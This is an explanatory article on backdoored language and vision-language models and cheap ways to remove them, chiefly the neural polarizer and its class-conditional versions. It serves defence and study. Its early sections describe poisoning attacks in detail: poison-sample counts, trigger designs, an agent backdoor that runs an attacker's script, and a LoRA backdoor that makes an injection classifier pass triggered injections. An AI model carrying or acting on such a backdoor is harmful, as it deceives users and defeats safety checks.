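# Removing backdoors from large language and vision-language models on a small fine-tuning budget

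## Backdoors in large models and the cost of repairing them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a patch of pixels in a photograph or any other pattern that training can tie to a response. That response, called the target behaviour, can range from a wrong label to a malicious command. Researchers first built backdoors into small image classifiers, which can now be repaired with little computation. One such repair, the neural polarizer, is a single trained layer that filters the trigger's effect out of the classifier's internal features. Language models and models that handle both images and text are often hundreds of times larger, and people who have a suspect one usually cannot afford to retrain it.

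*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple text backdoor, created by adding poisoned documents to the training data of language models. Each document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (a token is a word or word fragment). The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to a summary by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on this data continues the opening of a scientific paper fluently, but produces multilingual nonsense when the trigger is added to the same opening.

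The image example uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) part of the model on 3,000 images with questions and answers. In the poisoned examples, the image had a small patch and the answer was "you have been hacked lol". The resulting model describes ordinary photographs as before but gives the attacker's sentence when the patch is present. Other attacks in their tests replace the visible patch with a faint picture blended over the whole image, or with a warp too slight for a person to notice.

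Two numbers describe a backdoored model before and after a repair. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean utility is how well the model does its ordinary work on inputs without a trigger. A good repair brings the ASR close to zero and leaves clean utility unchanged. Neither number has a standard measurement, so comparisons between papers are unreliable. If the target behaviour is a fixed sentence, researchers can count how often the model produces it. For gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is under a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. In their backdoored models, perplexity rose by more than 200. Clean utility can mean accuracy on a single task or a score on a broad multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, which *Backdooring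 Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses.

### How a backdoor gets in

Language models are first trained, or pretrained, on text scraped from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of what an attacker posts in comment sections would reach a training set. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Of the comments they simulated on those pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. An attempted comment therefore has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the data. At that rate, an attack would still affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. To get 250 documents into the data, an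 attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from poisoned web text, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs terminal commands. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might well include. On 92.7% of triggered prompts, the largest agent issued a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts, which is a looser measure of success than single-try ASR. Clean utility did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

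The two studies found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ASR rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, and ordinary instruction training removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. The studies used models of different scales and measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable. But Graf and colleagues' preference has no trigger, so it shows up during ordinary training, where it can be corrected, while a response to a rare pattern mostly does not.

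Attackers could also insert backdoors through fine-tuning data. Developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical this is less closely than they have studied poisoning web pages.

An attacker has more options when the victim downloads a checkpoint, a file of finished weights. Das and colleagues point out that on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face, the attacker may be the model's builder, who has no data curator to evade and can poison any share of the training set, even all of it. The trigger can then be a whole topic. For example, the model might disparage a certain politician whenever a prompt concerns that politician, with no odd word in the prompt for a filter to catch. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues,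 2026) describes BadEdit, an attack that needs very little training because it writes the link between trigger and target directly into the weights of a few layers, using about 15 samples. It also describes an attack whose backdoor lies dormant in the published model and becomes active when the user fine-tunes it. This attack was tested only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but it raises the possibility that fine-tuning intended to repair a model could activate a backdoor.

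The last way in is a third-party LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in large matrices. Instead of changing such a matrix $W$, LoRA keeps it frozen, meaning unchanged, and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ 16 rows and 4,096 columns, where 16 is the adapter's rank. Together, $B$ and $A$ hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$, so the adapter file is small. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters.

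Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored an adapter that turns a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider inserts into a model's input. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean training examples. Each poisoned example contained the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" followed by an injection, and was labeled "benign". The resulting adapter classified every triggered injection in the test as benign, and its clean accuracy of 95.7% matched that of an unpoisoned adapter. The attack failed almost completely with 10 poisoned examples. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 15 were enough.

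### How few poisoned examples it takes

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or double that amount. The gibberish backdoor failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets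 the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one simple behaviour, measured immediately after pretraining. Anthropic cautions that it may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a more ambitious attack needs more documents. In a variant of their experiment with a rare string as the trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts after training on 2,500 poisoned documents, again with 32 attempts at each prompt. Reaching 20% took 200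 times as many documents. These were single runs, and the lowest dose produced a higher rate than the second lowest, so 1.4% is better read as slightly above zero than as a measurement. Even a rate that low may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

Clean data does not reliably dilute the poison either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples, but it never showed the target behaviour, which was to answer in German when the user's name was Michael. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same format, it did so 72% of the time. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean examples, which show the same task without the behaviour, so training ties the behaviour to the trigger. The result is not evidence that clean fine-tuning afterwards strengthens a backdoor, because they mixed the clean and poisoned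 data in one training run. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the ASR slowly fell.

### The parts of a model that a repair can reach

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers and that each token's list is 4,096 numbers long, which is typical of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

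What connects the layers is the residual stream, a running sum of activations from which every layer reads and to which it adds. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write the step at layer $\ell$, for the token at position $i$, as

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + W^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} z^{\text{attn}}_{\ell,i} + W^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell} z^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell,i}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first from its attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and then from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The $z$ terms are intermediate activations inside those two parts, and the $W$ matrices write them into the stream. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes in response to a trigger stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A defender can therefore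 change the $W$ matrices, or leave them unchanged and alter the stream itself.

Vision-language models come in two kinds. The first, named after CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), matches images with text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place their outputs in a shared space. The model trains on batches of captioned images and learns to place each image close to its own caption and far from the others in the batch. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. A backdoor in this kind of model places any image containing the trigger close to a caption chosen by the attacker.

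Models like CLIP are unusually easy to poison. Huang, Erfani and colleagues note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) that attacks on supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images, generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis, who introduced the attack on CLIP in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), needed to poison only 0.01%, or about 300 images in a data set of 3 million. A backdoor may also arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional one in CC3M, a widely used set of captioned web images, and showed that a popular open model from the OpenCLIP project had learned it.

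The second kind writes text about images. It has an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector that converts image features into a form the language model can read. (Some papers call the connector an adapter, which can cause confusion with LoRA.) The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer connector that merges each square of four neighbouring image features into one token. Users who adapt such a model to a task often fine-tune only the connector. Yang and colleagues also restrict their attacker to the connector, reasoning that anyone can detect tampering in the encoder or language model by comparing them with the published originals. That comparison cannot detect a backdoor already present in the originals. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses a CLIP image encoder (*Counting Circuits*, 2026), so a model of this design could inherit a backdoor from the encoder's pretraining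 and still match the published weights.

### What training costs in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual accounting goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, and assumes the optimizer Adam and mixed precision, in which most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down for each parameter: 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which training should move it), 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. That makes 16 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters needs

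$$7 \times 10^9 \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 112 \text{ GB}$$

before it has stored a single activation. Common data-centre GPUs with 80 GB cannot hold this. If the weights stay frozen, only the first 2 bytes remain, and the same model takes 14 GB.

In a model shaped like Llama 2 7B, with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the simplest filtering layer would be a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Its 16.8 million parameters would be 0.24% of the model and, at 16 bytes each, would add 0.27 GB of memory. Rank-16 LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices would have about 40 million parameters.

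| What the defender trains | Parameters trained | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 7 billion | 112 GB |
| LoRA adapters of rank 16 in every layer | 40 million | 14.6 GB |
| One inserted layer of 4,096 by 4,096 | 16.8 million | 14.3 GB |
| Nothing (the model only runs) | 0 | 14 GB |

Full fine-tuning would need less memory, about 10 bytes per parameter or 70 GB, if Adam's averages took 8 bits each, a setting Lelle used for the adapters. The table also slightly understates what the small repairs require, because it leaves out activations and time. To train an inserted layer, the defender must still run every example through the whole model and then carry the gradient back from the output, through the frozen layers, to the new layer. The closer that layer is to the input, the more activations the computer has to keep. The new layer is also small only relative to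 the full model, since its one matrix has more parameters than ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million.

### What a defender may lack

A defender may be short of six resources: computing power (including memory), clean data, a clean reference model, knowledge of the trigger, knowledge of the target behaviour, and time to spend on each query. Published repairs require different resources, and one that performs well in tests can be useless to a defender who lacks a resource it requires.

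Clean data are examples that the defender trusts to be free of poison. Yang and colleagues criticise existing repairs for typically needing hundreds of them. Li and colleagues warn that a defence may fail or make things worse if the defender's examples of harmful behaviour do not match what the attacker planted.

A clean reference model is a trusted model to compare with the suspect one, often the original from before fine-tuning. The user of a LoRA adapter normally has one, since the base model is public and a checksum can confirm that nobody has altered it. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender can get the connector's original weights. Kim and colleagues assume no reference, which is safer for a checkpoint of uncertain origin. Running a 7-billion-parameter reference model beside the suspect one takes another 14 GB of memory.

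Papers differ most in what they assume the defender knows about the trigger. Das and colleagues assume the defender knows nothing about it. Kim and colleagues assume an earlier search has already found it, so the defender can put it into a prompt and observe the target behaviour. A phrase similar to the trigger sometimes activates the backdoor too. Lelle's adapter, trained on one RFC citation, responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time but to similar-looking citations of other standards only 17% of the time, so the defender would have had to guess the right family of citations.

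A defender may know the target behaviour but not the trigger. For example, a company might reasonably suppose that an attacker wants its coding assistant to write insecure code, but not know what input would trigger it. Time per query becomes a constraint when a defence does extra work on every request, such as running a second model alongside the first. For a service with many users, this extra work can soon cost more than a one-off repair.

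Everything above assumes that the defender has access to the model's weights. Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface can filter its inputs and outputs but cannot repair the model itself.

A defender who has the model's weights can either remove the backdoor or suppress it. Removal changes the weights so that the trigger no longer works, and afterwards the model runs at its usual speed. Suppression leaves the backdoor in place and interferes with the input, the activations or the output while the model runs. Das and colleagues tried one defence of each sort, fine-tuning the suspect model in one and checking its output against a second model in the other. Both mitigated the attacks, but with either a substantial loss of utility or heavy computation.

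A filtering layer fits neither description neatly. As with removal, the defender trains it once and it adds almost no computation to each query, but the original weights stay frozen with the backdoor still in them. Anyone who copies those weights without the layer gets the backdoor too. This hardly matters if the model runs only on a single server the defender controls, but it matters a good deal if the defender plans to publish the repaired model or give it to others for further fine-tuning.

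## A filtering layer inserted into an image classifier

Most image classifier repairs that need little compute change the classifier's weights, either by deleting some of them or by training them all a little further. The neural polarizer, introduced in 2023, leaves those weights frozen. It is the simplest working example of a filtering layer, although the main tests used a network with only about 11 million parameters.

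### Earlier repairs

Researchers still use six repairs from 2018 to 2022 as baselines, and have since tried three of them (fine-pruning, ANP and CLP) on vision-language models.

Fine-pruning (2018) is based on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary images. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that barely respond, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy.

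With Neural Cleanse (2019), the defender tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is probably the attacker's target. The defender then trains the model to classify images correctly even with the pattern on them.

In neural attention distillation, or NAD (2021), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data to serve as a teacher. The defender then trains the suspect model until its layers respond most strongly to the same image regions as the teacher's.

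Adversarial neuron pruning, or ANP (2021), removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, because neurons involved in a backdoor tend to be fragile. The defender finds them by disturbing the neurons slightly in whatever way most reduces the model's accuracy on clean images.

Channel Lipschitz pruning, or CLP (2022), requires no data. A channel is one of the parallel feature detectors in a layer, and its Lipschitz constant is the most it can amplify a change in its input. The defender calculates an upper bound on this constant from the weights and removes channels whose bound is far above their layer's average, since a small trigger needs strong amplification to override the rest of the image.

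In implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, or i-BAU (2022), the defender alternates between finding one perturbation that makes the model misclassify many clean images and fine-tuning the whole network to classify those images correctly despite it. "Implicit" refers to how the defender calculates the weight change, which accounts for how the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change.

### How the neural polarizer works

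*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds a trained layer inside an image classifier. The method treats a triggered image as a mixture of ordinary content and trigger. The layer should let only the ordinary content through, as an optical polarizer lets through only light waves that vibrate in one plane.

Partway through a classifier, an image has become a stack of grids, one for each channel. Every position in the grid therefore has a list of $C$ numbers, where $C$ is the number of channels. The polarizer multiplies each list by the same $C \times C$ matrix, an operation known as a 1×1 convolution, and then rescales and shifts each channel, which is batch normalisation. For the list $z$ at one position, the output is

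$$g(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{Az - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A$, the scales $\gamma$ and the shifts $\beta$. The mean and standard deviation of each channel are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The output has the same shape as the input, so it can pass directly to the next frozen layer.

If a trigger always added some multiple of a unit vector $u$ to the activations, the layer could remove it by multiplying the activations by $A = I - uu^{\top}$, which deletes the component along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Real triggers are more complicated and the defender does not know $u$, so training has to find a suitable matrix. Training starts from the identity matrix, so the layer does not change the model's behaviour at first.

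The main tests used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of a standard classifier, with the polarizer near the end of the network. The network has 512 channels at that point, so the polarizer has about 263,000 parameters, a little over 2% of the classifier's total.

The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so Zhu and colleagues substitute a guess for each when training the layer. A defender who knew both could simply add the trigger to clean images and adjust the layer until the model classified them correctly.

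Their guess for the target class is the runner-up, the wrong class that the model currently considers most likely:

$$y' = \arg\max_{k \neq y} \hat f_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $y$ its correct class, and $\hat f_k$ the score that the model with the polarizer gives to class $k$. If the model rates a picture of a dog as 90% dog and 6% cat, the guess is "cat". The guess can differ between images and changes during training, so the defender does not have to assume that the attacker chose only one target.

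In place of the trigger, the method uses a small change to the pixels that pushes the image towards the guessed class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \text{CE}\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\, y'\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model is confident in class $y'$. The bound $\rho$ limits the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Zhu and colleagues set it to 3 for 32-by-32-pixel images and 6 for 64-by-64-pixel images. The search, called projected gradient descent, takes five steps. Each step computes which pixel changes would make the guessed class more likely, moves the image in that direction, and scales the perturbation back if it exceeds the bound.

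A perturbation of this kind is a plausible substitute for a trigger because a trigger also changes an image slightly and makes the model assign it to a particular class. Zhu and colleagues checked the resemblance on one example of the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image. Inside the backdoored model, the image with the targeted perturbation was at a distance of 36.4 from the triggered image, compared with 93.8 for an image with an untargeted perturbation, which may push towards any wrong class.

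The layer then trains on three losses. Writing $s_k$ for the probability that the repaired model gives to class $k$, they are

$$L_{\text{clean}} = -\log s_y(x)$$

$$L_{\text{target}} = -\log\big(1 - s_{y'}(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{recover}} = -\log s_y(x+\delta^*) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k\neq y} s_k(x+\delta^*)\Big)$$

The clean loss keeps ordinary images in their correct classes. The target loss penalises the model for putting a perturbed image in the guessed class, and the recovery loss penalises it for not putting that image in its correct class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the total loss is $L_{\text{clean}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{recover}}$.

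Suppose the classifier assigns the perturbed dog picture a 95% probability of being a cat and 3% of being a dog. With natural logarithms, the clean loss is $-\log 0.90 = 0.11$, the target loss is $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$, and the recovery loss is $-\log 0.03 - \log 0.05 = 6.50$. The weighted total is $0.11 + 1.20 + 2.60 = 3.91$, almost all of it from the perturbed image. The layer can therefore reduce the total most easily by suppressing whatever the perturbation added to the activations, while leaving the activations for the unperturbed picture unchanged.

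The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Insert the layer as an identity and train it for five epochs (passes through the data) on clean images alone.
2. For each batch of clean images, find the runner-up class of every image.
3. With the layer fixed, run the five-step search for each image's perturbation.
4. With the perturbations fixed, update the layer once to reduce the total loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 epochs.

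Most of the layer's effect comes from the perturbations. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer with the clean loss only, the Blended attack still succeeded on 99.63% of triggered images. With all three losses, its ASR was 0.41%. The clean loss alone was enough only against BadNets, an attack that uses a small white square, whose ASR fell to 1.18%. Targeted perturbations also worked better than untargeted ones. Against LF, an attack that hides its trigger in smooth, low-frequency changes across the image, untargeted perturbations left an ASR of 17.24%, while targeted ones reduced it to 0.21%.

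### How well the polarizer worked

Zhu and colleagues tested eight attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training data. They gave the defender 5% of the training images as clean data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The average ASR fell from 95.17% to 1.62%, and the average accuracy fell from 92.95% to 90.75%.

They combine the two changes into a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which runs from 0 to 1:

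$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{ASR}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ the fall in accuracy. Here they are 0.9355 and 0.0220, which gives

$$\text{DER} = \frac{0.9355 - 0.0220 + 1}{2} = 0.95675$$

The published figure is 95.67%.

A rating near 96% is easy to misread because a repair that changes nothing already scores 50%. A ruined CIFAR-10 classifier that gave the same harmless answer to every image would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of 10%, and would still score 56%. The highest possible rating also depends on how well the attack worked before the repair. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the attack initially succeeded only 27.81% of the time, so even a perfect repair could not have scored above 64%.

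DER also relies on average accuracy, which can hide large losses in single classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, used ANP to repair a backdoored 100-class classifier. Overall accuracy fell by 1.91 percentage points, while accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52. But in 36 of their 48 combinations of data set, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. They tested six repairs, including fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and i-BAU, but not the polarizer, so its losses in individual classes are unknown.

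The next table gives the 2023 averages over the eight attacks, with accuracy and ASR in percent. It includes entropy-based pruning (EP), which removes neurons whose activations have an unusual distribution. The times are for one repair on a single GPU.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 time (s) | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet ASR | Tiny ImageNet time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
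| None | 92.95 | 95.17 | – | 56.47 | 89.90 | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.51 | 15.49 | 1,169 | 49.02 | 23.53 | 3,357 |
| NAD | 91.88 | 25.61 | 74 | 50.68 | 28.86 | 351 |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.27 | 57.38 | 896 | 54.60 | 50.74 | 42,512 |
| ANP | 92.75 | 23.00 | 59 | 42.64 | 15.87 | 1,692 |
| i-BAU | 88.95 | 6.11 | 57 | 52.79 | 69.09 | 887 |
| EP | 91.32 | 30.43 | 132 | 55.55 | 31.30 | 302 |
| Neural polarizer | 90.75 | 1.62 | 55 | 50.54 | 2.17 | 332 |

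On Tiny ImageNet, the polarizer lowered accuracy by almost six points. i-BAU lowered it by 3.7 points and EP by 0.9, but neither removed the backdoors reliably. EP stopped five of the eight attacks almost completely and left the other three with ASRs between 67% and 93%. A defender might reasonably prefer EP if they knew to expect one of those five attacks, but would otherwise have to accept the polarizer's loss of accuracy.

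The results reported for older repairs depend heavily on their settings. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues reported that ANP reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 3.83%. In their 2025 follow-up, the same repair reduced it only to 39.14%, although the model had the same accuracy and ASR before the repair. A different pruning threshold probably explains the gap. In 2023 they had raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 because they found the recommended value too weak.

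#### Fifty clean images

The polarizer's advantage is clearest when clean data is scarce. With 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, an average of five per class, i-BAU badly damaged the classifier and often failed to remove the backdoor. SSBA, in the table below, is an attack that uses a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | ASR before repair | i-BAU: accuracy / ASR | ANP: accuracy / ASR | Polarizer: accuracy / ASR |
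|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79 | 64.60 / 22.10 | 85.57 / 1.52 | 86.91 / 0.20 |
| SSBA | 97.07 | 67.48 / 98.37 | 88.31 / 22.28 | 89.48 / 8.97 |
| LF | 99.06 | 70.26 / 99.31 | 89.99 / 18.77 | 88.18 / 10.83 |

The three models had accuracies of 92% to 93% before repair, so the polarizer lowered accuracy by three to five points. An ASR of 9% or 11% is much better than 97%, but an attacker who can try several images would still succeed. The polarizer most likely works well because 50 images can constrain 263,000 parameters better than 11 million, especially when the layer begins as an identity and needs only a small correction.

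#### Where the layer goes

The position of the layer matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues tried five positions in each of three other networks (VGG19, Inception-V3 and DenseNet161) against four attacks. The averages, in percent, were:

| Position of the layer | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 87.95 | 94.99 |
| Early | 53.74 | 32.51 |
| Middle | 85.94 | 40.61 |
| Third from last | 86.76 | 7.81 |
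| Second from last | 86.31 | 5.95 |
| Last | 86.73 | 3.19 |

Inserting the filtering layer early in Inception-V3 reduced accuracy to between 10% and 19%, close to guessing among ten classes. Zhu and colleagues explain that a slight change near the input grows as it passes through the network, while deeper activations separate trigger from content more clearly. Inserting the layer in the middle of a network reduces accuracy only slightly but often fails to remove the backdoor. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR, and so would not detect this failure from accuracy alone.

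The layer's design also affects the result. A version that only rescaled and shifted each activation separately, without mixing channels, left an average ASR of 70%. A version with two convolution and normalisation blocks in a row reduced the classifier to chance accuracy in four of seven tests, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to too little training data. The single block worked in all seven, so its success depends partly on having a size that suits this network and this amount of data.

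### Class-conditional versions

The weak point of the 2023 method is its guess at the target class. The follow-up, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), tested the same repair with different target labels against the Trojan attack. The ASR fell steadily and accuracy hardly changed when the repair used the attacker's real target, but the repair failed when the target was consistently wrong. With random targets or untargeted perturbations, the ASR swung up and down during training, so success depended on when the defender stopped training.

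A defender does not know the target during training. When the attack succeeds, however, the backdoored model outputs that very class. The class-conditional polarizer uses this output to choose how to filter, and classifies each image in two forward passes:

1. The original model classifies the image with no filter and predicts some class $c$.
2. The model classifies the image again with the filter for class $c$ in place, and the defender uses this second answer.

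If the image has a trigger and the attack works, $c$ is the attacker's target, so the second pass uses the filter that suppresses perturbations towards that target. If the attack fails, there is nothing to remove. The second pass adds little computation because the layers before the filter produce the same activations both times, so only the filter and the layers after it have to run again.

To prepare the filters, the defender trains with every class in turn as the target instead of using the runner-up. Zhu and colleagues built three versions:

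- The replicated version has a separate polarizer for each class.
- The embedding version has one shared filter. It represents the predicted class as an additional grid, which joins the other channels before they enter the filter.
- The attention version also shares one filter, but uses the predicted class to decide how strongly to mix the channels.

In the two shared versions, the filter for "cat" receives both clean pictures of cats and other pictures that a perturbation has pushed towards "cat". It therefore has to learn what distinguishes real cats from images that the perturbation makes the model classify as cats.

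Zhu and colleagues rank the three versions differently in different passages, but the attention version has the best averages. Over ten attacks, its DER was 95.88% on CIFAR-10, 97.90% on GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes) and 93.32% on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR to about 0.2% and the accuracy from 56.2% to 52.8%. The basic polarizer's accuracy in the same tests was 50.3%, so knowing the likely target recovers almost half of the accuracy that the basic version loses.

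The follow-up also compares the polarizers with newer repairs that fine-tune the whole classifier, and the basic polarizer has no clear lead over them. On GTSRB, FT-SAM, which searches for weights that tolerate small changes, had an average DER of 96.5%, compared with 95.7% for the basic polarizer. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 22%. SAU, which fine-tunes the network on perturbations that mislead both the original and the repaired model, kept about the same accuracy on Tiny ImageNet as the attention version. Its average ASR was 5.4%, mostly because of one attack that it failed to stop.

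#### The two theorems

Zhu and colleagues support the class-conditional design with two theorems. One concerns whether a suitable filter exists, and they prove it for a simplified classifier, trained with squared error, whose output is an inner product between an image's features $\phi(X)$ and a fixed vector $h$. (The formal setting is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.) They assume that different images always have different features, so a trigger never completely overwrites the original content. Let $M(X)$ be 1 if an image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. For every class $y$, there is then a non-trivial linear projection $P_y$ such that

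$$\text{Cov}\big(\langle P_y\,\phi(X), h\rangle,\; M(X) \,\big|\, Y=y\big) = 0$$

This projection removes the correlation, within the class, between the classifier's output and whether the image is poisoned, without changing the classifier. The proof constructs $P_y$ from the covariance between features and poisoning, which can be calculated only with poisoned examples. It does not follow that training on clean images will find such a filter, or that the filtered output will be correct. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result in 2023 for two-class classifiers, and noted that deep networks usually fall outside this setting.

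The other theorem concerns the training procedure. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of images from classes other than the target $T$, let $x_\Delta$ be image $x$ with the trigger, and let $h$ now be the repaired model. There are two assumptions: the backdoored model puts every triggered image in class $T$, and the trigger is no larger than the perturbation bound, so that $\|x_\Delta - x\|_p \le \rho$. Then

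$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[h(x_\Delta)=T] \;\le\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\rho} \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=T]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the ASR after repair, and the right side is the share of images that some permitted perturbation can push into the target class. The inequality holds because the trigger is one of the permitted perturbations, so every image it pushes into the target class also counts toward the right side. A filter that withstands every perturbation up to size $\rho$ therefore also stops the trigger.

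In practice the guarantee is weaker. The five-step search finds a strong perturbation but not necessarily the strongest, and it runs on a small set of clean images. The trigger may also be larger than the theorem assumes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if these range from 0 to 1, a trigger that changes each of them by just 0.06 has a size of 3.3, above the bound of 3. The Blended trigger mixes in a second picture at 20% strength and may well exceed the bound. The attention version still reduced Blended's ASR to 0.07%, so the repair can work where the theorem may not apply, though the evidence in such cases is only experimental.

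### Disagreement as a detector

A defender can also use the filtering layer to detect triggered inputs. The model classifies each image with and without the filter, and the defender flags the image if the two answers differ. The filter should change little on a clean image, but when a trigger is present, the unfiltered model gives the attacker's class and the filtered model should give another.

In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, this rule flagged an average of 99.68% of triggered images and 5.52% of clean ones. The best of four other detectors, IBD-PSC, flagged 79.65% and 8.28%. The rule requires no extra computation with a class-conditional polarizer, which already uses both answers.

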